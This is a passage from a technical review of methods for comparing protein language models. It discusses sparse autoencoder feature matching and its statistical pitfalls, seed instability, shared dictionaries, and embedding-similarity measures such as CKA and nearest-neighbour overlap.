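| $b_1$ (model B) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| $b_2$ (model B) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| $b_3$ (model B) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has a mean of 1. Subtracting it gives $(3, -1, -1, 1, -1, -1)$ for $a$ and $(2, -1, -1, 2, -1, -1)$ for $b_1$. The products of these deviations add up to 12, and the squares add up to 14 and 12, so $r = 12/\sqrt{14 \times 12} \approx 0.93$. Feature $b_1$ is the best match for $a$ and passes the threshold. Feature $b_3$ is active at one of the same cysteines as $a$ but has a correlation of zero, because it is inactive at the residue where $a$ is most active.

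Feature $b_2$ would also have passed, although it does not respond to the second cysteine. Six residues are far too few to tell whether $a$ responds to zinc-binding cysteines in general or mainly to the first cysteine of the motif. Real comparisons need many thousands of residues, especially for features that are rarely active.

### Chance matches

A large test set does not remove the other problem, which is that each feature of A gets to choose its partner from thousands of candidates. If an unrelated pair passes the threshold with probability $p$, and the $M$ candidates are independent, then a feature finds at least one match by chance with probability

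$$1 - (1 - p)^M$$

Suppose the test set has about 67,000 residues and every feature is active on exactly one of them, chosen at random. Two unrelated features then have probability $p = 0.000015$ of being active on the same residue, which makes them perfectly correlated. If a feature is compared with $M = 10{,}240$ unrelated candidates, the size of Simon and Zou's dictionary, the chance of at least one such match is about 14 per cent. With six layers of that size, it is about 60 per cent.

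This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real pair of models. The value of $p$ is invented and was chosen to put the result near the 14.2 per cent that Steenwyk reports as the permutation null for ESM-2 and ESM-3. Real candidates are also not independent. For example, ESM-2's three closely related kinase features give a search fewer than three independent chances to find a match.

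A shuffling test does not assume independence. It scrambles the order of the residues in B's activations, repeats the whole search, and counts how many features of A still match a feature in B. The shuffled search has to redo every selection step in the real search, including the choice of layer.

A full shuffle is a lenient control, however, because it also breaks the link between activations and amino acids. Two models that each have a feature for tryptophan will easily score higher than the shuffled data, even if neither has learned anything about proteins beyond which amino acid is at each position. A stricter version would shuffle activations only among residues with the same amino acid. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied the same idea to database labels. It tested whether zinc features in Boltz-1, an open-source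 program that predicts protein structures, were more active at zinc-binding sites than at other histidines and cysteines. Four features were, by a factor of 6 to 13.

### Splitting, rotation and one-to-one matching

In many-to-one matching, each feature of A is matched to the most similar feature of B, so several features of A can share the same match. In one-to-one matching, each feature can have only one partner, and researchers usually compute the pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the assignment with the highest total similarity.

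The choice between many-to-one and one-to-one matching matters when one SAE represents as several features what another represents as one, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose B has a feature for both cysteines in CPECGK, with activations $(3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0)$, and A has a separate feature for each. Many-to-one matching pairs both of A's features with B's feature, while one-to-one matching leaves one of them with a worse partner or none. At a threshold of 0.7, neither rule finds a match, because each of A's features correlates with B's at only 0.63. When the features are rare, as they are in real proteins, the correlation approaches $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$ for two equal halves and $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$ for three equal parts. A feature that splits three ways would therefore look absent from the other model, even though that model has features for all its parts.

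Two SAEs can also describe the same plane with different directions. Suppose a model represents which way each residue of an alpha helix faces. Since the helix turns steadily, the natural representation is a circle in a plane. One SAE might describe that plane with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another with $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Both pairs reconstruct every point of the circle perfectly. But for points spread evenly around it, the coordinate along $(1, 0)$ correlates with the coordinate along $(0.71, 0.71)$ at only $\cos 45° \approx 0.71$. The SAE encoder also replaces negative values with zero, which lowers the correlation to about 0.59. A comparison of subspaces would show that the two SAEs agree completely, even though their individual features correlate only moderately.

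### Two SAEs on the same model

Because SAE training starts from random weights, two SAEs trained on the same network can differ. This limits how well SAEs trained on ESM-2 and RITA can agree. Even if RITA were an exact copy of ESM-2, their SAEs would agree only as well as two SAEs trained on ESM-2 do.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this on text language models. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. Both SAEs work in the same embedding space, so their feature directions could be compared directly by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each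 with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42 per cent of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

Adding more SAEs recovers some of the missing features but not all. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were still meaningful to people, so a clear interpretation doesn't mean a feature will recur. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another SAE was active on fragments of words.

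Rates of agreement vary widely with the setup. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. This agreement is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but the study matched features by decoder direction alone and used a different network and a smaller dictionary.

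At the other extreme, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) finds that only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of features match between seeds, when a match requires two features to be each other's nearest neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.7. It attributes the low rate to large dictionaries, here eight times as wide as the model's embeddings. But Paulo and Belrose found far better agreement with a dictionary about 43 times as wide, so dictionary size can't be the whole explanation. The matching rule probably doesn't fully explain the low rate either, since Gerasimov and colleagues got almost identical results from one-to-one and many-to-one matching, and Paulo and Belrose also found little difference. Training time is a more plausible cause, because both groups report better agreement between SAEs that train for longer.

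*How Pruning Reshapes Features* also compared SAEs trained on a model with SAEs trained on a lightly pruned copy, from which some weights had been deleted. They matched at 50 to 80 per cent, far above the rate for two seeds on one unchanged model. The SAEs on the original and the copy apparently started from the same seed, which may explain the higher rate. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed also explains an earlier positive result on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, because Google DeepMind had used one seed for all the SAEs. A comparison between protein models should therefore give each SAE its own seed.

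The type of SAE also affects how reproducible the features are. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ most active features at each position, and increasing $k$ makes the features less reproducible. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56 per cent at $k = 128$ and almost none at $k = 256$. The older type, which uses the sparsity penalty $\lambda \sum_i |f_i|$, is much more stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, 81 per cent of its features almost always reappeared, but it explained only 83 per cent of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 89 per cent for the main TopK version. Researchers can therefore raise the agreement between two models by choosing an SAE that explains less of the variance in both.

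Some of the instability arises because SAEs trained with different seeds divide the same subspace in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen by training SAEs on artificial 32-dimensional data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time. Similarly, the subspace spanned by GPT-2's unstable features in one SAE captured most of the subspace spanned by the unstable features in another. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

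The evidence closest to protein language models is less reassuring. Jedryszek and Crook compared three SAEs on Boltz-1. For each of 35 concepts in each of 21 layers, they took the feature that detected the concept best and checked whether both other SAEs contained it. 56 per cent of these features recurred for amino acid identity, compared with 16 per cent for secondary structure (helices and strands) and 15 per cent for functional annotations such as binding sites. All four zinc features were unstable, and so was a feature for the histidine in the HRD motif, a short pattern in the active site of protein kinases. These features did not seem to share a subspace across seeds either, since their average subspace stability was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for amino acid features.

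In Boltz-1, the features that simply follow the letters were stable, and those that depend on biological context were not. This is nearly the reverse of GPT-2, where the unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and the stable ones were often more abstract. If protein language models behave like Boltz-1, comparisons will tend to miss the features that biologists care about most. But five motif features from one layer are a small sample, and the SAEs allowed 256 of their 2,048 features to be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found almost no stable features at that value of $k$, so the settings may partly explain the instability.

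The most useful baseline for comparing two protein models would be the agreement between two SAEs trained on the same model, measured for each model with the same rule and threshold. If ESM-2 and RITA shared 38 per cent of their features, that would count as nearly complete agreement if two SAEs on ESM-2 shared 42 per cent, but as poor agreement if they shared 90 per cent.

Averages over many features can be more reliable than individual features. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* reports that the main difference it found between ESM-2 and RITA holds across SAE initialisations, and showing this doesn't require matching individual features.

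### Comparing the arrangement of matched features

Even if two SAEs learn different features, those features might be arranged in similar ways. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on pairs of text models. They paired features by highest activation correlation, then compared the decoder directions of the pairs using two scores that ignore rotation. SVCCA measures how well linear combinations of the directions in the two models line up, and RSA measures whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. To estimate the scores expected by chance, they paired the same features at random and recomputed both.

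For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The models therefore shared linear structure more clearly than they shared the distances between features. Some groups of features with related meanings were also similar across models. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs. But 21 features about countries in Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B scored 0.39, which was not significantly above chance.

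These scores cover only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose most activating words did not overlap, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. Typically about 20 per cent of pairs remained. They began removing the punctuation, space and padding pairs after noticing that these lowered the scores. The random pairings show that the remaining features correspond, but the result gives little information about the other 80 per cent.

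SAE quality also affected the share of pairs that passed the filters. Only 2 to 4 per cent passed when Lan and colleagues used SAEs they had trained themselves on 100 million tokens. They attribute this low share to the short training, since some of the public SAEs had been trained on about 8 billion tokens.

Their experiments also show that correlated activations are not enough to establish a shared subspace. In some layers, the paired features had an average activation correlation of around 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only about 0.03. The features were active on similar words, but their directions were arranged in almost unrelated ways in the two models.

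### One autoencoder for several models

Another approach avoids matching by training one dictionary on several models at once. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does this for three image networks: DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same 6,144 features. At each training step, the program picks one network at random, encodes its embeddings of a batch of images into the shared features, and uses these to reconstruct the embeddings of all three networks. The loss is the total reconstruction error. Each feature therefore has to help reconstruct the embeddings of every network, so the features don't need to be matched afterwards.

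On images outside the training set, the shared features explained 59 to 77 per cent of the variance when used to reconstruct the activations of the network they came from, and 25 to 45 per cent when used to reconstruct those of another. The networks thus share substantial information, but much of what each one represents does not carry over. Thasarathan and colleagues also found that joint training uncovered shared features that separate SAEs had missed. This could mean that joint training avoids some of the instability between seeds, or that training for shared features creates some that neither network has on its own.

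Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and co-authors introduced in 2024, also use a shared list of features but encode all the models' embeddings together. Each model's encoder produces a contribution, the crosscoder adds them up, and a separate decoder for each model reconstructs its embeddings from the sum. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, point out that because the sum contains information from every model, good reconstruction doesn't show that any one model contains the shared feature. When they used a crosscoder's encoders one at a time, the encoders generally could not reconstruct the other model's embeddings and did not agree on which features were active.

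Dhimoila and colleagues separate two goals that such methods often confuse. For embeddings $x_A$ and $x_B$ of the same input, with encoders $E$ and decoders $D$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} = \lVert D_B(E_A(x_A)) - x_B \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \lVert E_A(x_A) - E_B(x_B) \rVert^2$$

Translation succeeds if the features computed from A can reconstruct B's embedding. Consistency requires the same features to be active, at the same strength, in both models. Translation can succeed without consistency because an SAE has more features than the embedding has dimensions, so different activations can reconstruct the same embedding. In the two-neuron example, $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(3, 1, 1)$ do so. If A's encoder produced one and B's the other, translation would be perfect even though the second and third features were active in only one model.

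In Dhimoila and colleagues' tests, training for one goal did not reliably achieve the other, so they built an SAE that penalises both errors. It matched or exceeded crosscoders and universal SAEs on the measures those methods target, and needed matching inputs for as little as 1 per cent of the data. Far more matching inputs are available for protein models that read single amino acids, because every residue in every sequence gives a matching pair.

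A shared dictionary can give the same number to two unrelated features, so its matches still need to be compared with chance. One could train a second dictionary after shuffling one model's residues so that they no longer line up with the other's. If ESM-2's features then reconstructed RITA's embeddings almost as well as before, the shared numbering would be no evidence of shared features.

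## Agreement between whole embedding spaces

Comparing models feature by feature depends on how well sparse autoencoders recover the features. One can instead compare the embeddings directly, by checking whether two models place the same proteins close together. ESM-2 and ProtT5 have unrelated coordinates, but within each model one can measure whether haemoglobin is closer to myoglobin than to insulin. If the two models agree on many such comparisons, their embedding spaces are arranged similarly, even if no one has matched their individual features.

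These comparisons became popular after Huh and co-authors proposed in 2024 that models converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their evidence came from image and text models, and other researchers have since applied the same measures to proteins.

### Four measures

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the simplest measure. For each of $m$ proteins, one lists the $k$ nearest proteins in model A and the $k$ nearest in model B, and computes the share that the two lists have in common:

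$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the list for protein $i$ in model A. In the example below, $k = 2$ and each model places five proteins at invented positions on a line.

| Protein | Position in A | Two nearest in A | Position in B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 0 | myoglobin, insulin | 0 | myoglobin, subtilisin | 1 of 2 |
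| Myoglobin | 1 | haemoglobin, insulin | 2 | haemoglobin, subtilisin | 1 of 2 |
| Insulin | 5 | chymotrypsin, myoglobin | 10 | chymotrypsin, subtilisin | 1 of 2 |
| Chymotrypsin | 8 | subtilisin, insulin | 9 | insulin, subtilisin | 2 of 2 |
| Subtilisin | 10 | chymotrypsin, insulin | 5 | myoglobin, chymotrypsin | 1 of 2 |

The overlap is $(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.6$. This sounds high, but unrelated models would score 0.5 on average. Each list contains $k$ of the $m - 1$ other proteins, so any neighbour in A appears in B's list by chance with probability

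$$\frac{k}{m-1} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

With $k = 1$, the overlap is again 0.6, because three of the five proteins have the same nearest neighbour in both models. The chance level is only 0.25, so the same score is better evidence of agreement.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of proteins instead of only the closest ones. One subtracts each model's average embedding and then computes the inner product of every two embeddings, which gives a table of similarities $K_{ij}$ for model A and $L_{ij}$ for model B. CKA measures how closely the two tables match:

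$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2 \, \sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score equals 1 when the tables are proportional, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either space doesn't change it. The five proteins score 0.43, while randomly re-pairing the proteins would give 0.25 on average.

Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, or CKNNA, combines the two ideas. It uses the same tables but counts only pairs in which protein $j$ is among the $k$ nearest to protein $i$ in both models:

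$$\mathrm{Align}(K, L) = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\mathrm{Align}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Align}(K, K)\,\mathrm{Align}(L, L)}}$$

The factor $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 for such pairs and 0 for all others. In the example, CKNNA at $k = 2$ is 0.49. CKNNA depends on which proteins are neighbours and on how similar their embeddings are.

Intrinsic dimension describes a single model. It is roughly the number of coordinates one needs to locate a protein within the region that the embeddings occupy, which can be far smaller than the length of the embedding. A sheet of paper crumpled in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although each point on it has three coordinates. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each protein to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally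 likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as its radius to the power $d$, so

$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > t\right) = t^{-d}, \qquad \hat d = \frac{m}{\sum_i \ln (r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

The estimator infers the dimension from how much farther away a point's second-nearest neighbour is than its nearest. The difference is typically about 12 per cent in 6 dimensions and about 3 per cent in 25.

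### Sequence models and structure models

The broadest comparison that includes proteins is by Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. They compared 59 models of molecules, materials, proteins and text, although that total counts some networks more than once and includes a random baseline. They averaged each model's last hidden layer over all atoms or residues to get one embedding per structure. For proteins, they used CKNNA with $k = 25$ to compare the models' embeddings of 50,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank.

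Protein sequence models aligned with protein structure models nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of small-molecule models in which one model took a text encoding of the molecule and the other took the positions of its atoms. Edamadaka and colleagues connect the stronger protein alignment with evidence that large sequence models implicitly learn how proteins fold.

Seven entries in the list take a protein's sequence: three sizes of ESM-2, two of ESM C, and the sequence versions of ESM-3 and ProstT5, a model that translates between amino acids and a structural alphabet. Four take structure: the structure versions of ESM-3 and ProstT5, plus ESM-IF1 and ProteinMPNN. Of the 28 possible pairs of a sequence entry with a structure entry, two pair a network with itself on different inputs, one for ESM-3 and one for ProstT5. Agreement within those two pairs shows that one network learned to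 connect its inputs, which its developers trained it to do.

Removing two of the 28 pairs would probably not change the overall result much. But 14 of the 28 involve the structure version of ESM-3 or ProstT5, and both networks also learned from sequences. The other 14 pairs are a better test because they compare a sequence entry with ESM-IF1 or ProteinMPNN, which start from only a protein's structure.

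Even ESM-IF1 and ProteinMPNN are trained to predict amino acids, as the sequence models are. These inverse-folding models predict a sequence that would fold into a given structure, so their final layers, like those of ESM-2, prepare amino acid predictions. Averaged over a whole protein, such a layer could largely reflect how much of each amino acid the protein contains. Two models' embeddings could then align because both reflect a high leucine content, for example, even if they share no more detailed information about the protein's fold. Measuring how well each model's embeddings align with the twenty amino acid frequencies alone would test this.

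Two other findings in the study are relevant to universality, but they come from models of materials and small molecules, and protein models may not follow the same patterns. First, models become more alike as they perform better. Edamadaka and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's error in predicting energies with its similarity to the best model. Second, the similarity between models depends mostly on training data when inputs are familiar and on architecture when they are unfamiliar. For example, on familiar materials, two models with different architectures trained on the same dataset were more alike than two models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. On unfamiliar molecules, models grouped by architecture, and nearly all of them represented similar but incomplete information.

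### Intrinsic dimension from layer to layer

A last-layer comparison also leaves out most of the network. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) measured intrinsic dimension at every layer of three ESM-2 models, using 25,299 proteins. Intrinsic dimension rose in the first third of each network, to about 20 in the 35-million-parameter model, 25 in the 650-million-parameter model and 32 in the 3-billion-parameter model. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again near the output.

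The low plateau was almost the same in all three models, although their embeddings ranged from 480 to 2,560 numbers long. Earlier work had measured dimensions between 6 and 12 directly from alignments of related protein sequences. Valeriani and colleagues therefore suggest that the plateau reflects how much evolution allows proteins to vary. The plateau appeared during training, so it isn't a fixed property of the network's design. In the 650-million-parameter model, the early peak formed first, and the dimension of the middle layers fell substantially between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps.

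The middle layers also contained the most information about distant evolutionary relationships. For 10,256 protein domains, Valeriani and colleagues measured the share of each domain's ten nearest neighbours that belonged to the same superfamily, a group of distantly related families, after excluding neighbours from its own family. The share was about 0.8 in the plateau and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. The final layers turn the representation back into predictions of individual amino acids, and some of the information about relationships becomes harder to find by distance. The last-layer agreement that Edamadaka and colleagues measured is therefore a poor guide to agreement in the middle layers.

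The doctoral thesis *Protein Language Models* (Villegas García, 2025) extended the analysis to Ankh, ESM-3, ProstT5 and the ProtTrans models, which include ProtT5. The test set had about 5,700 proteins from bacteria and archaea, no two more than 50 per cent identical. All the models, even those trained on structural information, followed the same broad pattern of an early peak, a minimum and a final rise. Some had a longer peak, and not all had ESM-2's long plateau.

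DNA models varied much more. Nucleotide Transformer has the same architecture as ESM-2, and a version trained on the human reference genome had a similar profile, but in versions trained on many human genomes the dimension kept rising through the network. In the second generation of the model, the dimension rose sharply in the first layer and then declined steadily. HyenaDNA and Caduceus, which are not transformers, each had one broad peak.

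Villegas García concludes that protein language models appear to converge on a universal representation. The contrast with DNA shows that using a transformer isn't enough to produce the protein profile. But the DNA models learned from very different collections of sequences, while the protein models learned from overlapping ones, so similar training data could explain why the protein models' profiles agree.

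A shared profile is also weak evidence of a shared representation, because intrinsic dimension measures how many independent ways the embeddings vary, not what those ways represent. Suppose model A places proteins on a flat sheet by length and charge, and model B does so by hydrophobicity and number of helices. Both have an intrinsic dimension of 2, yet they could have no more neighbours in common than expected by chance.

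The profile also depends on the scale of measurement. The thesis reports protein curves estimated from each protein's four nearest neighbours. With larger neighbourhoods, the plateau became a peak in every protein model, and no single neighbourhood size gave stable estimates for all layers. Villegas García suggests that the embeddings either lie on a strongly curved surface or form tight clusters. Clusters would be unsurprising, since proteins come in families. If the embeddings do form clusters, the plateau's low dimension would describe variation within clusters more than the arrangement of protein space as a whole.

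### Where protein models' spaces differ

Embedding spaces can also differ in isotropy, which is how evenly the embeddings spread across directions. Villegas García found that protein language models have outlier dimensions, coordinates that behave very differently from the rest. One of them correlated strongly with intrinsically disordered regions, stretches of protein with no fixed shape. If such a coordinate is large in one model and small in another, the first may place two proteins close together mainly because both are disordered, while the second places them far apart.

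A difference in isotropy can lower the measured agreement even when two models represent the same information. Suppose models A and B both have one coordinate for disorder and others for family, but B multiplies the disorder coordinate by ten. A linear map converts either space into the other without error, so a linear classifier could recover the same properties from both. A protein's nearest neighbours could still be very different in the two spaces. Low neighbour overlap therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing from one of the models.

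One measure of how evenly the embeddings spread is the participation ratio, which counts the directions that carry a substantial share of the variance. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along perpendicular directions, chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, it is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For a 320-dimensional embedding with equal variance in every direction, the participation ratio is 320. If one direction has 100 times the variance of each of the others, the ratio falls to $419^2/10{,}319 \approx 17$. A single outlier direction can therefore make the embedding behave as if it had far fewer dimensions in measures that use inner products.

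Averaging over residues removes other differences. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) points out that a model represents a protein as a series of residue embeddings, and that the average discards the shape of this series. For example, if residue embeddings did not depend on context, a protein and a scrambled version of it would have the same average. Context makes the averages differ in real models, but averaging over hundreds of residues can still obscure details about a few of them.

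*Cross-Granularity Representations for Biological Sequences* (Xiao, Breitling and colleagues, 2025) uses ESM embeddings to predict which building block an enzyme domain selects when a microbe assembles certain natural products, including some antibiotics. Averaging the embeddings over ten residues near the domain's binding pocket gave better predictions than averaging over the entire domain. Two models could agree well on whole-protein averages while differing at those ten residues.

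The same study compared ESM with BiGCARP, a model that takes whole protein domains from the Pfam database as input instead of amino acids. BiGCARP learned from about 127,000 biosynthetic gene clusters, groups of neighbouring genes that together make a natural product. It represents which domains occur together but has no access to the residues inside them. Initialising its input embeddings with ESM's embeddings of the same domains had hardly improved its performance.

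Xiao and colleagues used CKA to compare BiGCARP's layers with each other, and to compare versions of BiGCARP trained from ESM embeddings and from random numbers. BiGCARP's early layers transformed the space so much that the later layers did not retain the information from ESM. On prediction tasks, ESM provided better local information, BiGCARP provided better information about the whole gene cluster, and combining them helped on a task that needed both. The CKA scores compare versions of BiGCARP with each other, so they do not directly measure how far BiGCARP is from ESM.

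BiGCARP differs from ESM in its units, data and network design, so it isn't evidence against agreement among models that read single amino acids. It does suggest that such agreement depends on the models' inputs and prediction targets. A result on architectural universality for residue-level transformers would not automatically extend to a class $K$ that includes models like BiGCARP.

### Network size and chance agreement

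Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also questioned the similarity measures themselves. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a study of image and text models, they identified two ways larger networks can appear more alike without sharing anything.

One is width, the length of the embedding. In a wide space with few inputs, unrelated embeddings have many opportunities to vary together by accident. As Shi and colleagues show, the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs is exactly

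$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{m-1}$$

With 1,001 proteins, unrelated embeddings would have an average CKA of 0.32 if both models had participation ratios of 320, but only 0.017 if both had ratios of 17. Chance CKA therefore depends on isotropy as well as on the number of proteins, while the chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(m-1)$ for every model.

The reported score also depends on which layers are compared. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For two networks with 33 layers each, this is the highest of 1,089 scores, which tends to be high even if all of them reflect chance.

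Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling which inputs belong together and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. They then set a threshold $c$ that shuffled data rarely exceed and rescale the original score:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right)$$

If the original score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.32, the calibrated score is about 0.12. For image and text models, this correction largely removed the trend for larger models to agree more on global measures such as CKA. The models still agreed on which inputs were nearest neighbours, but they agreed much less on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other.

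The protein result of Edamadaka and colleagues would probably still hold after this correction. They used 50,000 structures, so the chance level for neighbour overlap at $k = 25$ is only 0.0005. The chance level for CKA is higher, but would be at most about 0.03 for two embeddings of 1,536 numbers each, the width of the ESM-3 model they tested. They also compared only last layers, so they did not search for the best-matching pair of layers.

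A full shuffle is a lenient control here, as it is for individual features, because two models that represented only amino acid composition would easily pass it. Shuffling only among proteins of similar length and composition would be stricter, and shuffling within families would show whether two models agree on anything beyond family membership.

### Sample size and the scale of comparison

An above-chance score doesn't show how detailed the agreement is. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) reexamined the image-text evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, which came from only 1,024 image-caption pairs. In a sample that small, an image of a car may have no close match, so its nearest neighbours can be the same in a vision model and a language model simply because the sample contains nothing closer. In a larger sample, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may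 be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model may be a caption that mentions the same make.

Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between nearest neighbours in image and text models, at $k = 10$, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 when they searched among 15 million. The overlap fell far less between models trained on the same kind of data. Agreement between image and text models was stable when $k$ stayed at 1 per cent of the sample. The researchers conclude that image and text models share broad categories but not the fine arrangement within them.

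Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly due to a change of scale. The ten nearest neighbours in a large sample lie much closer than the ten nearest in a small one, so they are a different criterion of agreement. They argue that comparisons across sample sizes should instead keep $k/m$, the ratio of neighbours to sample size, constant. In their tests, results for $k = 10$ and $k = 100$ at the same ratio differed by no more than 4 per cent.

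They also measured how fast overlap at a fixed $k$ falls as the sample grows from 256 to 16,384 images. On logarithmic axes, chance agreement would have a slope of $-1$. The median slope was $-0.57$ for pairs of a vision and a language model, $-0.21$ for pairs of vision models and $-0.01$ for copies of one language model trained from different seeds. The slope distinguishes broad agreement from agreement that persists in fine detail. Measuring it for ESM-2 paired with RITA or ProteinMPNN would be more informative than a single score.

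By this standard, the protein comparison already used a fine scale, since 25 neighbours among 50,000 structures are 0.05 per cent of the sample, compared with about 1 per cent in the original image-text experiments. This difference also means that we can't directly compare scores from the two studies, although Edamadaka and colleagues note that their small-molecule values exceed the highest values for images and text. They found that the ranking of model pairs stayed mostly the same for $k$ between 2 and 2,500, but they checked this on a dataset of materials.

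Near-duplicates are a bigger problem for the protein score. Biologists often solve the structure of the same protein many times, with different mutations or bound molecules, and each version has its own entry in the Protein Data Bank. Because near-duplicates inflate overlap, Koepke and colleagues removed them from their large samples. Edamadaka and colleagues sampled structures at random and don't mention removing any.

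Multiple versions of the same protein in a sample can make two models appear to agree at a fine scale when both models merely group those versions together. If the sample contains 100 versions of one protein, any reasonable model will place them closer to each other than to anything else, so the 25 nearest neighbours of each version will all be versions of that protein. Even if two models rank these versions in unrelated ways, their neighbour lists will overlap by $25/99 \approx 0.25$ on average, about 500 times the chance level for the full sample.

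Duplicates can also lower the score. If two entries have identical sequences but slightly different structures, a sequence model gives them the same embedding, while a structure model gives them different ones. The sequence model therefore cannot rank one above the other. Koepke and colleagues found that overlap falls when one input has several valid partners. The net effect of duplicates on the protein score is therefore uncertain. This also makes "nearly twice" hard to interpret, since the small-molecule dataset probably has a different share of near-duplicates. Repeating the comparison with one structure per cluster of similar sequences would resolve much of this uncertainty.

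### Neighbours, distances and preprocessing

The image and text studies also disagree about which aspects of the arrangement models share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement extends beyond nearest neighbours. The paper compares minimum spanning trees, each of which connects all the inputs in one model using links with the shortest possible total length. The trees of vision and language models shared links even after calibration, and the agreement generally increased with model capability. It weakened when the lengths of the shared links also had to match.

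Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the image-text pairs they examined, these links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links. The tree comparison therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour result and adds only limited evidence of a shared large-scale arrangement.

Shi and colleagues also question whether Gröger and colleagues have ruled out global agreement. Larger networks often have some layers with a high participation ratio, which raise the threshold for the best score over all layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between model size and CKA was 0.68 before calibration and $-0.85$ after it. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families they tested. Calibration also had almost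 no effect on a version of CKA whose chance level is zero. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

For proteins, this matters most for claims that larger or better models agree more. A study testing such a claim should fix the layers in advance or use the corrected version of CKA. The dispute doesn't directly affect the result for sequence and structure models, which concerns the level of agreement rather than a trend with size.

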